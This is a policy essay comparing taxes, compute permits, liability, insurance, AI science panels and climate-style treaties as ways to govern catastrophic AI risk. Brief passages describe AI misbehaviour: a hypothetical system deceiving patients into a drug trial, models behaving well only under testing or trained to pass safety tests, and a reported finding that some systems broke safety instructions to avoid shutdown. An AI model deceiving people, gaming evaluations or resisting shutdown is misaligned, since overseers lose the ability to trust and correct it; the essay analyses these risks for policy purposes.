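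Narrow AI systems, built for a single task, might provide benefits with less risk, much as wind and solar power provide energy with lower emissions. A model that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up drug research without being able to run a company or break into a network. In Jones's calculation, longer lives justify most of the acceptable risk. If narrow medical systems could halve the death rate by themselves, a riskier general system would add only faster growth. Putting that case into Jones's formula, with a risk aversion of 2, lowers the acceptable risk from 29 percent to 4.3 percent.

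A wind farm supplies the same electricity as a coal plant, but a narrow AI system can replace a general one only for particular uses, such as predicting protein shapes or reading medical scans. A protein model is no substitute for a general assistant when customers want general ability. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, like the drug-design tool that produced thousands of toxic molecules. The comparison with clean energy also fails in computer security, where even a narrow tool for finding flaws would be useful to a thief.

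Fossil fuels also brought enormous benefits, so the benefits of AI can't by themselves rule out a tax. Coal powered factories and railways long before solar panels could replace it. A carbon tax takes those benefits into account because people who value electricity at more than its full cost, including the tax, keep buying it.

A tax on coal can leave out the value of electricity because most of that value goes to the people who pay for the electricity. But an invention that others can copy, or a security patch that protects millions of strangers, mostly benefits people who don't pay for it. In this respect AI today is more like coal in 1800 than coal now. The steam engine also had large unpriced benefits, and factory owners had few other ways to get the same power. A heavy tax on coal in 1800 might have delayed the industrial growth that later paid for developing solar panels. But burning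 coal for another decade then couldn't have killed everyone, so people had time to find substitutes.

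## Taxes, tradable permits and liability for AI risk

Governments have three main ways to make polluters account for the harm they do to others. They can tax the pollution, limit it with tradable permits, or let the victims sue. Economists and lawyers have proposed all three for AI. Each remedy requires some fact about the risk that nobody knows yet, but the missing fact isn't always the same, so one remedy may be usable where another is not.

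### When a company is more optimistic than the public

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a company with a new AI system that may harm people who don't use it. The company can sell the system to everyone at once or start with a trial on a limited group of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. After the trial, the company decides whether to sell the system to everyone or withdraw it.

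One way to tax the company is to charge it for harm after the harm happens. The company then expects to pay for all the harm it does to others, so if it agrees with the public about the risk, it makes the choices that are best for everyone, including how large a trial to run.

The tax fails if the company is more optimistic than the public. Suppose the system is worth $3 to each user and the company can charge that much. For each user, the public expects $5 of harm to other people, while the company expects only $1. The alternative is a tax that the regulator sets in advance, using the public's estimate:

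| | Tax on actual harm | Tax set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Tax the company expects to pay | $1 | $5 |
| Profit the company expects | +$2 | –$2 |
| What the company does | Releases the system | Holds it back |
| Public's estimate of the net gain from release | –$2 | –$2 |

Under the tax on actual harm, the company goes ahead with a system that the public expects to do more harm than good. It does so because it expects to owe little, not because it plans to avoid paying, like the chief executive in an earlier example who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 billion. But the model uses the public's beliefs to evaluate each policy. If the company is right about the risk, the tax set in advance blocks a useful product.

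### Why a tax set in advance leads to oversized trials

The $5 tax stops the full release, but it doesn't lead the company to choose the right size for the trial. A trial is worth running because the system may turn out to be harmless, in which case the company can sell it to everyone. An optimistic company thinks this outcome is likely, so it values the trial more than the public does.

In a numerical example, the system does either no harm or $10 of harm per user. The public thinks the two are equally likely, while the company puts the chance of harm at 10 percent, so the average harm they expect is still $5 and $1 per user, respectively. There are a million potential users, and the chance that a trial shows whether the system is harmful is the square root of the share who take part. A trial on a quarter of them therefore has a 50 percent chance of giving an answer.

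The company loses $2 on each trial user, because it pays a $5 tax and charges $3. If the trial shows that the system is harmless, selling it to everyone is worth $3 million. The public thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the system is harmless, which gives an expected value of $1.5 million, while the company's estimate of 90 percent gives $2.7 million. The best trial has about 141,000 users by the public's estimate, but the company would choose about 456,000.

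Raising the tax on trials to $6.60 per user would cut this company's trial to 141,000 users. But the same rate would cut the trial of a company that shared the public's beliefs to about 43,000, which is too small. The regulator would need a different rate for each company, depending on what its managers believe. Asking them wouldn't help, because pessimistic companies pay less than optimistic ones under the ideal tax, so every company would have a reason to say it was worried.

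### Testing first, then approval

Guerreiro and colleagues get the best result without any tax. The regulator caps the size of the trial, here at 141,000 users, then either approves a full release or orders the company to withdraw the system. An optimistic company runs the largest trial it can, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the company believes. A tax could do the same only if it took all the revenue of any company that exceeded the limit, which would effectively be a ban.

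Approval also works when a company can't pay for all the harm it does. Such a company ignores any damage it couldn't pay for if it is taxed on actual harm, and it still runs too large a trial if it is taxed in advance.

There are precedents for limited trials. Britain's financial regulator set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015 to let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since done something similar. Governments have also let companies test self-driving cars in limited areas before deciding on wider use.

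The model assumes that the company can undo a trial and that harm grows with the number of users. These assumptions are reasonable for a system that might help people commit fraud. They don't hold for a system that could copy itself elsewhere during the trial, and a system that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass the trial. Any test for these dangers would have to take place before anyone outside the company used the system, and researchers would have to be able to trust the result.

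### Which AI harms suit a tax

Faivre and Cen list eight kinds of harm from AI and find that some suit taxation much better than others. Electricity and water use are among the easiest to tax, because utilities already meter them and a data centre can cut its use. When a company replaces employees with AI, the government loses payroll taxes, and a tax on AI services or profits could replace some of that revenue.

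Privacy violations and discrimination are poor candidates for taxes or tradable permits. A price would imply that some amount of discrimination is acceptable as long as the company pays for it.

For catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits. If the government took half of all profits above $10 billion, a company that made a profit of $30 billion would owe $10 billion whether its models were safe or dangerous, and a company that lost money would owe nothing. Faivre and Cen accept that the tax doesn't price harm at the margin. They also consider discounts for models that do well on safety tests, but a company might then train its models to pass the tests and change little else.

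A profits tax could still pay for oversight. Congress gave up to $10 million for 2026 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. A levy of 0.1 percent of sales on a company with $50 billion in sales would raise $50 million, five times as much. Congress can also pass a tax by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas most other AI laws would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

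US politicians have so far put forward taxes that don't depend on how dangerous a company's models are. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time, stock-based tax that large AI companies would pay into a public wealth fund. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use.

### Taxes on tokens and chips

A token tax is also mainly an economic measure. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the tokens an AI company sells. At a rate of 10 percent, the company would pay the government 10 cents per dollar of tokens sold. The tax is meant to replace lost taxes on wages, protect living standards and keep governments dependent on their citizens. The money would go to the customer's country, so countries without their own AI companies would also benefit.

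Irwin and colleagues say that AI safety research has focused on dangerous capabilities and neglected these economic risks. Their proposed tax would do little to limit those capabilities. It applies only to final consumers, so a business that bought tokens to automate its own research would pay nothing. People who run models on their own hardware would also avoid the tax unless governments found a way to track the chips.

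They prefer taxing tokens to taxing computation because a token is a steadier measure of the work AI takes over from people. If a developer halves the computation needed to write the same 1,000 tokens, a tax on computation falls by half, while the token tax stays the same. Neither tax depends on how dangerous the tokens are.

Taxes on AI chips and computing power have similar aims. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* divides supporters of these taxes into those who want to slow job losses and those who want to replace taxes on labour, perhaps to fund a basic income. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give a reason to replace labour taxes. If AI can do all essential work, they expect nearly all income to eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as computers and robots. Taxes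 on wages would then raise very little.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, quoted in Reason, compare taxing computing power to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". This is a good argument against a tax meant only to raise money, since governments can raise money in ways that harm growth less. It is a weaker argument against a safety tax, because nobody thought that making more steel might cause human extinction.

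*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that can tax unsafe AI development or subsidise safe development. Both policies can reduce the risk, but only the tax can go too far and hold back useful innovation. The model leaves out competition between countries, which may regulate too little to get ahead of one another. It also assumes that the government can tell safe from unsafe development, which is what regulators find hardest.

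### Fixing the price or the quantity

A permit scheme fixes the quantity and lets the price vary. If the government knew what companies would pay for each unit, it could get the same result with a tax or with permits. It usually doesn't know, and Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper on prices and quantities shows which policy makes the less costly mistake:

advantage of a tax over permits = σ² × (c – b) / (2c²)

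Here σ² measures how uncertain the government is about companies' costs. The slope c is how fast the cost of cutting one more unit rises as companies cut more, and b is how fast the harm from one more unit rises as companies use more. A tax is better than permits if c is greater than b, and worse if c is smaller.

Suppose AI companies would pay $100 billion for the first unit of compute, $99 billion for the next, and so on. The government wants them to use 50 units, so it either sets a tax of $50 billion a unit or issues 50 permits. Each unit then turns out to be worth $20 billion more to the companies than the government thought. Under the tax, they use 70 units. Under the permits, they still use 50, and the price of a permit rises to $70 billion.

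| | Every unit does $50 billion of harm | Disaster costing $10 trillion above 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of $50 billion a unit | 70 units, the right amount | 70 units, and the disaster happens |
| 50 permits | 50 units, with $200 billion of net benefit lost | 50 units, and no disaster |

A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm whether the world emits slightly more or slightly less that year. Under Weitzman's rule, this favours a tax. A known danger threshold for AI would favour permits, because a tax set slightly too low could lead companies to cross it.

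But nobody knows where such a threshold would be. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units, as in the earlier example, then from the start each unit adds the same 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Expected harm rises in a straight line, as it does for carbon, so Weitzman's rule again favours a tax. The argument for a cap is strong only if the regulator has some idea of where the danger begins.

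### Risk-weighted compute permits

In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published Christoph's proposal for tradable AI permits, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. He uses the European carbon market as a model and notes that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent, despite its early troubles. Other climate policies, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, also contributed to the fall.

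Under Christoph's scheme, a regulator decides which training runs are high-stakes and caps the total compute for them. Developers buy permits at auction and can trade them. Independent evaluators give each developer a risk multiplier, which is lower for better safeguards. Random audits and rising penalties enforce the rules, and some of the auction money pays for auditors and testing in poorer countries.

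Suppose one permit covers 10^25 operations at a multiplier of 1 and costs $20 million, and two companies each plan a run of 3 × 10^26 operations:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Permits needed before weighting | 30 | 30 |
| Risk multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 24 | 45 |
| Cost | $480 million | $900 million |

If the careless company cut its multiplier to 1, it would save 15 permits, or $300 million, so it would be willing to spend up to that much on better safeguards. The multiplier works like a smoke tax that falls when the brickworks fits a filter. An ordinary compute tax doesn't reward better safeguards.

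The multiplier would have to be accurate, however. If the careless company's run is 100 times as dangerous, charging it less than twice as much barely reflects the difference. A multiplier set too low also loosens the cap. If every developer gets a multiplier of 0.8, 100 permits cover 125 units of compute.

Trading compute permits creates a problem that trading carbon permits doesn't. When one power station buys another's permits, the damage from carbon dioxide stays the same. But if ten AI companies hold ten permits each and one of them buys the rest, it can train a model with ten times the compute. Total compute hasn't changed, yet this model might be far more dangerous than ten smaller ones. A leading company might also buy permits to keep its rivals from using them, which is easier in a market with few buyers.

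Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk. He points out that bank regulators face the same difficulty. They make banks hold more capital against riskier loans, so the banks try to make their loans look safe. He concludes that imperfect pricing is still better than none.

Banking is only a partly reassuring example, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks built up large holdings of mortgage securities that the rules treated as low-risk. Imperfect pricing is better than none if it at least encourages companies to reduce risk. Whether risk-weighted permits would do so depends on how well evaluators assess risk.

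### A cap that has little to do with safety

The similarly named scheme in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) is instead meant to save energy and help academics and small companies compete with the largest AI developers. It would limit the electricity companies use to run models, but not to train them, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on training would damage research.

The government would give out allowances for free, using this formula:

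allowances = computation × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the electricity that one unit of computation should use, and the assistance factor lets the government favour some companies, such as users of clean energy. A company that does 1,000 units of computation, with a benchmark of 0.9 megawatt-hours per unit and an assistance factor of 1, receives allowances for 900 megawatt-hours. If it uses only 800, it can sell the other 100 allowances, and if it uses 1,000, it has to buy 100 more.

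Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would use less computation under their scheme, because every unit uses up an allowance that they could have sold. But they assume each company's allowances are fixed, while their formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. This makes the scheme closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap. In the example, the efficient company earns 100 spare allowances for every 1,000 units it computes, so it has a reason to compute more.

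The scheme could work against safety if small companies used the savings to build powerful models, since safety would then depend on more developers being careful. Bornstein and Bedi worry more about a few large companies having unchecked power. The scheme might well reduce that concentration, but a single dangerous training run would not need any allowances.

Another proposal is a deposit scheme, based on the refunds shops pay for empty bottles. An AI company would hand over money before releasing a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems for a set period. Unlike a fine, the deposit couldn't go unpaid because the company was bankrupt. But the size of the deposit would limit how much care it could encourage, and a developer would still get a full refund for a model that was only waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm.

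### Making developers pay for what goes wrong

One large advantage of liability over taxes and permits is that courts charge for the harm itself, so there is no need for a proxy such as compute. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil argues that US courts should make AI developers pay for the harm their systems do, even if the developers were careful.

At present, a victim usually has to prove negligence by showing that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If nobody has invented a reliable precaution, a developer that follows normal practice may owe nothing. Courts also rarely ask whether the activity itself was worth the risk. When a driver hits somebody, for example, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car.

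The law is stricter about activities that stay dangerous even when people take care, such as blasting or keeping a tiger. The tiger's owner pays if it bites someone, however strong the cage was. Weil thinks frontier AI development belongs in the same group. A developer would then have a reason to use everything it knows about its own model, and to hold the model back if no known safeguard makes it safe enough.

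Other writers on AI policy see a smaller role for lawsuits. Three of them would use liability to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place, and Weil responds to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024).

### Charging for near misses

Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave no functioning courts. Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The patients sue for their injuries, but the case also reveals that the developer released a system that deceives people to achieve its goals. A more cunning system might have waited for a chance to do much more damage.

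Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate, and that the extra damages would "pull forward" the liability for them.

The right amount depends on how many near misses happen for every catastrophe. For a catastrophe that would cost $20 trillion, it would be:

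| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | $2 trillion |
| 1,000 | $20 billion |
| 100,000 | $200 million |

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that insurers could cover all or most of a damages award of up to about $20 billion. The punitive award just fits within that limit if there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but no company could pay it if there are only 10. Weil agrees that punitive damages would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks in that case.

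Extinction is even harder to cover with awards for near misses. The deaths of all Americans would be a loss of $3.3 quadrillion, and covering it with awards of $20 billion each would take 165,000 near misses. Deceptive behaviour that serious might well come to court a few times before a catastrophe, but it is hard to believe it would do so 165,000 times.

Developers could also remove the near misses without removing the danger, for example by training a model to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits. Weil accepts this in the forum discussion *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, but replies that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one, so that a company saves most by fixing faults that could also cause a catastrophe. The rule is sensible, but a judge would need to know how the two harms are linked, and AI researchers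 don't know that yet.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) also raises legal objections. No court has used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. A company might struggle to learn anything useful from a rare, enormous award based on a jury's estimate of a disaster that never happened.

### What insurance adds

Liability, like any charge on actual harm, does little to restrain a developer who sincerely expects no disaster. Compulsory insurance could help, because the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk. An insurer that expects a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $20 billion claim each year has to charge at least $20 million a year, even if the developer thinks the chance is one in a million.

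Weil's framework therefore includes compulsory insurance. In the version described in Harvard College's (2026) announcement of a February talk, developers of models with more dangerous capabilities would have to carry more coverage. But an insurer only prices the claims it might have to pay, so a policy that pays up to $20 billion costs the same whether the worst possible accident would do $20 billion of damage or kill everyone.

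*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules for AI modeled on those for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a serious accident, regardless of fault, up to a fixed limit, and would have to carry insurance. The limit lets insurers estimate the most they could lose and keeps premiums affordable for a technology that may also benefit third parties.

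Weil rejects such a cap on liability for AI. He thinks a cap makes sense for getting money to victims but not for preventing the worst disasters, because a company has no financial reason to avoid damage above the cap. He is right about the incentive, though bankruptcy limits what a company can lose even without a cap. The main practical difference in his proposal is that companies would also pay for near misses.

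A government could insure the losses that private companies won't. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* favours this approach and proposes charging each developer a fee based on its risk. Government cover for terrorism and nuclear accidents provides precedents. The government could collect the fee every year without waiting for an accident. The insurance couldn't compensate anyone for extinction, but the fee could still discourage risky projects. To set it, officials would need to know how likely each developer is to cause a catastrophe, as they would for a Pigouvian tax.

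Weil recognises other limits to liability. No particular person could sue over AI-written election propaganda. A company that publishes its methods may push its rivals into rushing out dangerous models, but a court would not hold it responsible for those rivals' accidents. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a similar policy.

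### The missing fact behind each remedy

| Remedy | What the authorities would have to know |
|---|---|
| Tax set in advance | How much each model adds to the chance of a catastrophe |
| Tradable permits | Roughly how much compute is dangerous, and whether trading makes it more so |
| Risk-weighted permits | How much each safeguard reduces the danger |
| Punitive damages | How many near misses happen for every catastrophe |
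| Compulsory insurance | How likely large but payable claims are |
| Approval after testing | Whether a model's expected harm is greater than its benefit |

Approval decisions require the least precise information. If a system is worth $3 to each user and does either $5 or $50 of harm per user, a regulator can refuse to approve it without knowing which figure is right. Setting the correct tax would require knowing, because the tax would be ten times higher in the second case. Deciding how large a trial to allow takes more information, but a mistake there does less harm than a mistaken release.

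A regulator may be unable to decide even whether to approve the most powerful models. It should approve a model that would bring $50 billion of benefits if the model adds a 1 in a million chance that all Americans die, and refuse it if the model adds a 1 in 100 chance. Experts disagree so much about AI risk that the regulator can't rule out either number.

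## Climate treaties and science panels as templates

A regulator needs better evidence when it can't tell how dangerous a model is. It also needs other countries to act, because a company that can't get approval in one country could train its model in another. For climate change, governments have spent nearly forty years building a scientific panel to assess the evidence and treaties that commit countries to act on it. They have already copied the panel for AI, but AI treaties modeled on the climate ones are still proposals.

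### How climate scientists reach agreed findings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988, assesses published studies but does no research of its own. Every five to eight years, hundreds of scientists write a report on what those studies show.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains how IPCC authors reach agreement. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of scientists chooses among them for expertise and a mix of regions and disciplines. The authors meet repeatedly and argue until they agree, without ever voting, and outside reviewers comment on their drafts. They express any remaining uncertainty in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent.

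Government delegates must then approve the summary line by line. This takes days and tends to make the wording cautious. But a government that has approved a finding can't easily dispute it in the next round of treaty talks.

The IPCC slowly became more confident that humans were changing the climate. In 1995 it reported a "discernible" human influence. By 2001 it thought people were likely to have caused most of the recent warming, by 2007 very likely, and in 2021 it called human influence unequivocal. Governments had signed the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, long before the scientists were that sure. Perlo's *After Paris* (2025) argues that governments should likewise start negotiating over AI while experts still disagree.

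### Two science panels for AI

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments could not veto the text and are not committed to its findings. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, had more than 100 contributors and, as Inside Privacy notes, makes no policy recommendations. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second.

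The UN's own panel is newer. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that countries approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour. Two members are American and two are Chinese, but all 40 serve as individuals, not as government representatives.

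In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The report covers much more than catastrophe, including jobs, schools, human rights and child safety. United Nations (2026) describes the report as groundwork for a first comprehensive report in 2027.

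| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds, chosen for each report | More than 100 | 40, serving three years |
| Role of governments | Nominate authors and approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers | Approve the members |
| How members settle disagreements | Discussion until they agree, with fixed terms for doubt | The writers decide, and describe the disagreement | "Broad consensus", though members need not endorse every point |
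| Time between main reports | Five to eight years | About a year | A year |

### Whether consensus can keep up

The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would become three to eight times longer between one annual report and the next, and at least 380 times longer over a five-year IPCC cycle. A panel that copied the IPCC's schedule would therefore publish findings about systems no longer in use.

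Both AI panels have tried to avoid this delay. The International AI Safety Report published two short updates in late 2025. The UN panel will publish briefs on fast-moving subjects between its reports, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, and its next full report is due in time for a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. Both panels also save time by skipping line-by-line approval, but that approval is what ties governments to the IPCC's findings.

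Disagreement among researchers is harder to fix than delay. Their estimates of existential risk from AI run from 0 to 70 percent, and any statement they could all sign would contain very little. Bommasani regards the International AI Safety Report as the best summary of the evidence available, but not as a process for forming a consensus. His paper, written before the UN panel existed, proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, run such a process. He doesn't expect researchers to agree on everything, and the IPCC's standard terms for uncertainty would let them report where they differ.

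Even agreement on narrower questions would be useful. For example, if experts agree that current tests can't rule out deception, a regulator has a reason to demand better tests before approving a model. Setting a price also requires quantitative estimates. The IPCC can estimate how much warming another trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide will cause, but neither AI panel has a comparable figure.

Critics also question the UN panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) argues that the panel has close links to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The links don't show that any finding is wrong, and the July report is not favourable to the industry. But the panel asks governments to trust its judgement on a subject where hard evidence is scarce, so it has more reason than most panels to publish its members'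 interests.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

Three environmental treaties serve as models for AI, but they ask very different things of the countries that join:

| Treaty | What members agreed to do | Cost of staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, on a fixed timetable | No trade with members in those chemicals | Countries have phased out about 99 percent of them |
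| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Rich countries cut greenhouse gases by set amounts | None | Global emissions kept rising |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Each country sets its own target and updates it every five years | None | Forecasts of warming have fallen, but not to the agreed goal |

The Montreal Protocol covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which blocks the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Chemists could develop substitutes at modest cost.

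The treaty was also a very good bargain for the United States, the country that mattered most. A US government study from the time, which the economist Scott Barrett reproduces in his work on treaties, estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained roughly $1.4 trillion.

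A country that cuts carbon emissions alone gets nothing like this. If a country that suffers a tenth of the world's climate damage spends $50 to avoid a tonne of emissions, it prevents $190 of harm, but only $19 of that harm would have fallen on its own people. The country loses $31, even though the world as a whole benefits.

The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to discourage countries from staying out. Once most large economies had joined, countries outside the treaty could no longer trade CFCs with them. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their costs. Every country in the UN eventually joined.

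Air measurements can also reveal cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and measurements from nearby monitoring stations pointed to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on the factories responsible, and emissions soon fell. No instrument in one country can detect a banned AI model in another in this way.

Even this treaty had a harmful side effect. It encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this as an example of what happens when separate treaties cover connected problems. Governments did not agree to phase out hydrofluorocarbons until 2016, almost thirty years after the original treaty.

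### Why Kyoto and Paris fell short

The United States stayed out of Kyoto because the targets bound only rich countries. Months before the final talks, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries such as China. Perlo thinks the American absence wrecked the effort and blames negotiators who were too optimistic about American politics. Perlo also says many members missed their targets. The countries that stayed in did meet them on paper, some by buying credits from abroad and others because their industries had collapsed along with communism. But those countries produced a shrinking share of the world's emissions.

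The Paris negotiators drew the opposite lesson and dropped binding targets, partly so that a US president could join without a Senate vote. Nearly every country joined. Cihon and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth, since a treaty can have strict rules or many members but rarely both. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out that the only firm duty is to submit a target, so a country can promise little, or promise a lot and fail to deliver. Other governments may hesitate to criticise it if they are missing their own targets.

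If a US president can join a treaty unilaterally, a later president can leave it the same way. Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and the underlying climate convention. The United States faced no penalty under the agreement for any of this.

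The Paris Agreement still did some good. In 2015, researchers expected around 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. In 2025, the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C under existing policies. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of that drop. The projection still exceeds the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C.

### Proposals for AI treaties

Most proposals for an AI treaty start from the Paris Agreement because it is the climate treaty that powerful countries were willing to join. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* accepts that a binding treaty "may be untenable" and suggests voluntary commitments with peer review, divided by subject and phased in. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a stricter agreement in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations. It would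 combine regularly updated national commitments with the testing and verification used in nuclear arms control. It would also define frontier models, require companies to report incidents, and set rules for protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model.

An AI version of the Paris Agreement would lack a common unit of measurement. If a country pledges to cut its emissions by 40 percent, others can check whether it has done so. They would have little to compare or criticise in a pledge to develop AI responsibly, because they couldn't measure how far a country had fallen short. Palacio's list of testing and reporting duties is more promising, because an outsider can at least see whether a company has published a test or reported an accident.

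Perlo compares the international AI summits with the yearly UN climate conferences, which took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement. The AI summits have already had trouble agreeing on wording. At the third one, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a mild final declaration. US Vice President J.D. Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Perlo wants governments to draft binding terms now, so a text is ready if the risks become obvious.

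Josephine Schwab, who writes about both climate and AI governance, draws more on the Montreal Protocol. She suggests that people in AI safety tie the release of a model to specific test results, as ozone policy was tied to indicators that scientists could measure. She also suggests penalising withdrawal from an AI agreement, for example by restricting access to markets, and working through politicians and organisations that already have influence, because building new networks takes decades. She admits that the tests are hard to choose because AI changes so fast.

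Her second suggestion addresses the main reason Paris was weaker than Montreal, but it would be difficult to apply to AI. Trade bans on CFCs worked because most producers and customers were already in the treaty. The country most likely to stay out of an AI treaty is the United States, which has most of the computing power and designs most of the chips. Other countries could still put pressure on it, since a Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. But if the treaty's members banned AI trade with the United States, they would probably hurt themselves more than they hurt it.

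In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman proposes penalties that don't need a treaty. Her model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short of them. Banks then treat those countries as risky, which raises the cost of doing business there. For AI, independent experts would judge companies and states by results. Those that met the standards would gain access to markets, and the others would face rising costs. Wagman thinks an understanding between the United States and China would be essential but not enough.

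Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil went furthest, drafting a full treaty in 2023. It would ban anyone, civilian or military, from developing, owning or using an AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, and would regulate systems above 10^21. California's threshold for extra oversight is a hundred times higher than the treaty's threshold for a ban. The treaty would regulate GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and would require companies to withdraw every leading model now on sale.

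The draft requires countries to declare where they keep large numbers of advanced chips and to practise stopping a training run in an emergency. Member countries would meet at least once a year to adjust the limits, because better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires. A planned agency could lift the ban once it had strong evidence that people could build such systems safely.

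By Schwab's standards, the draft has a measurable trigger but no penalty for leaving. A country may leave on six months' notice if it decides that events have endangered its "supreme interests", a phrase borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft also doesn't restrict trade with countries that stay out. It would take effect once two countries had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. The Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until it had been ratified by countries responsible for at least 55 percent of rich countries' emissions. This requirement delayed the treaty for years but ensured that it covered a large share of the problem.

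### The Manchester Compact

The most prominent official plan is British. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
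- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The British summit is planned for November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before it introduces an AI law at home.

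So far the plan resembles the Paris Agreement more than the Montreal Protocol. It has shared goals and some openness about progress, but no limits and no announced penalty for refusing. The second and third aims are the most practical, because outsiders can check whether a developer has reported an incident or let an inspector in. The first aim describes a problem that researchers haven't solved.

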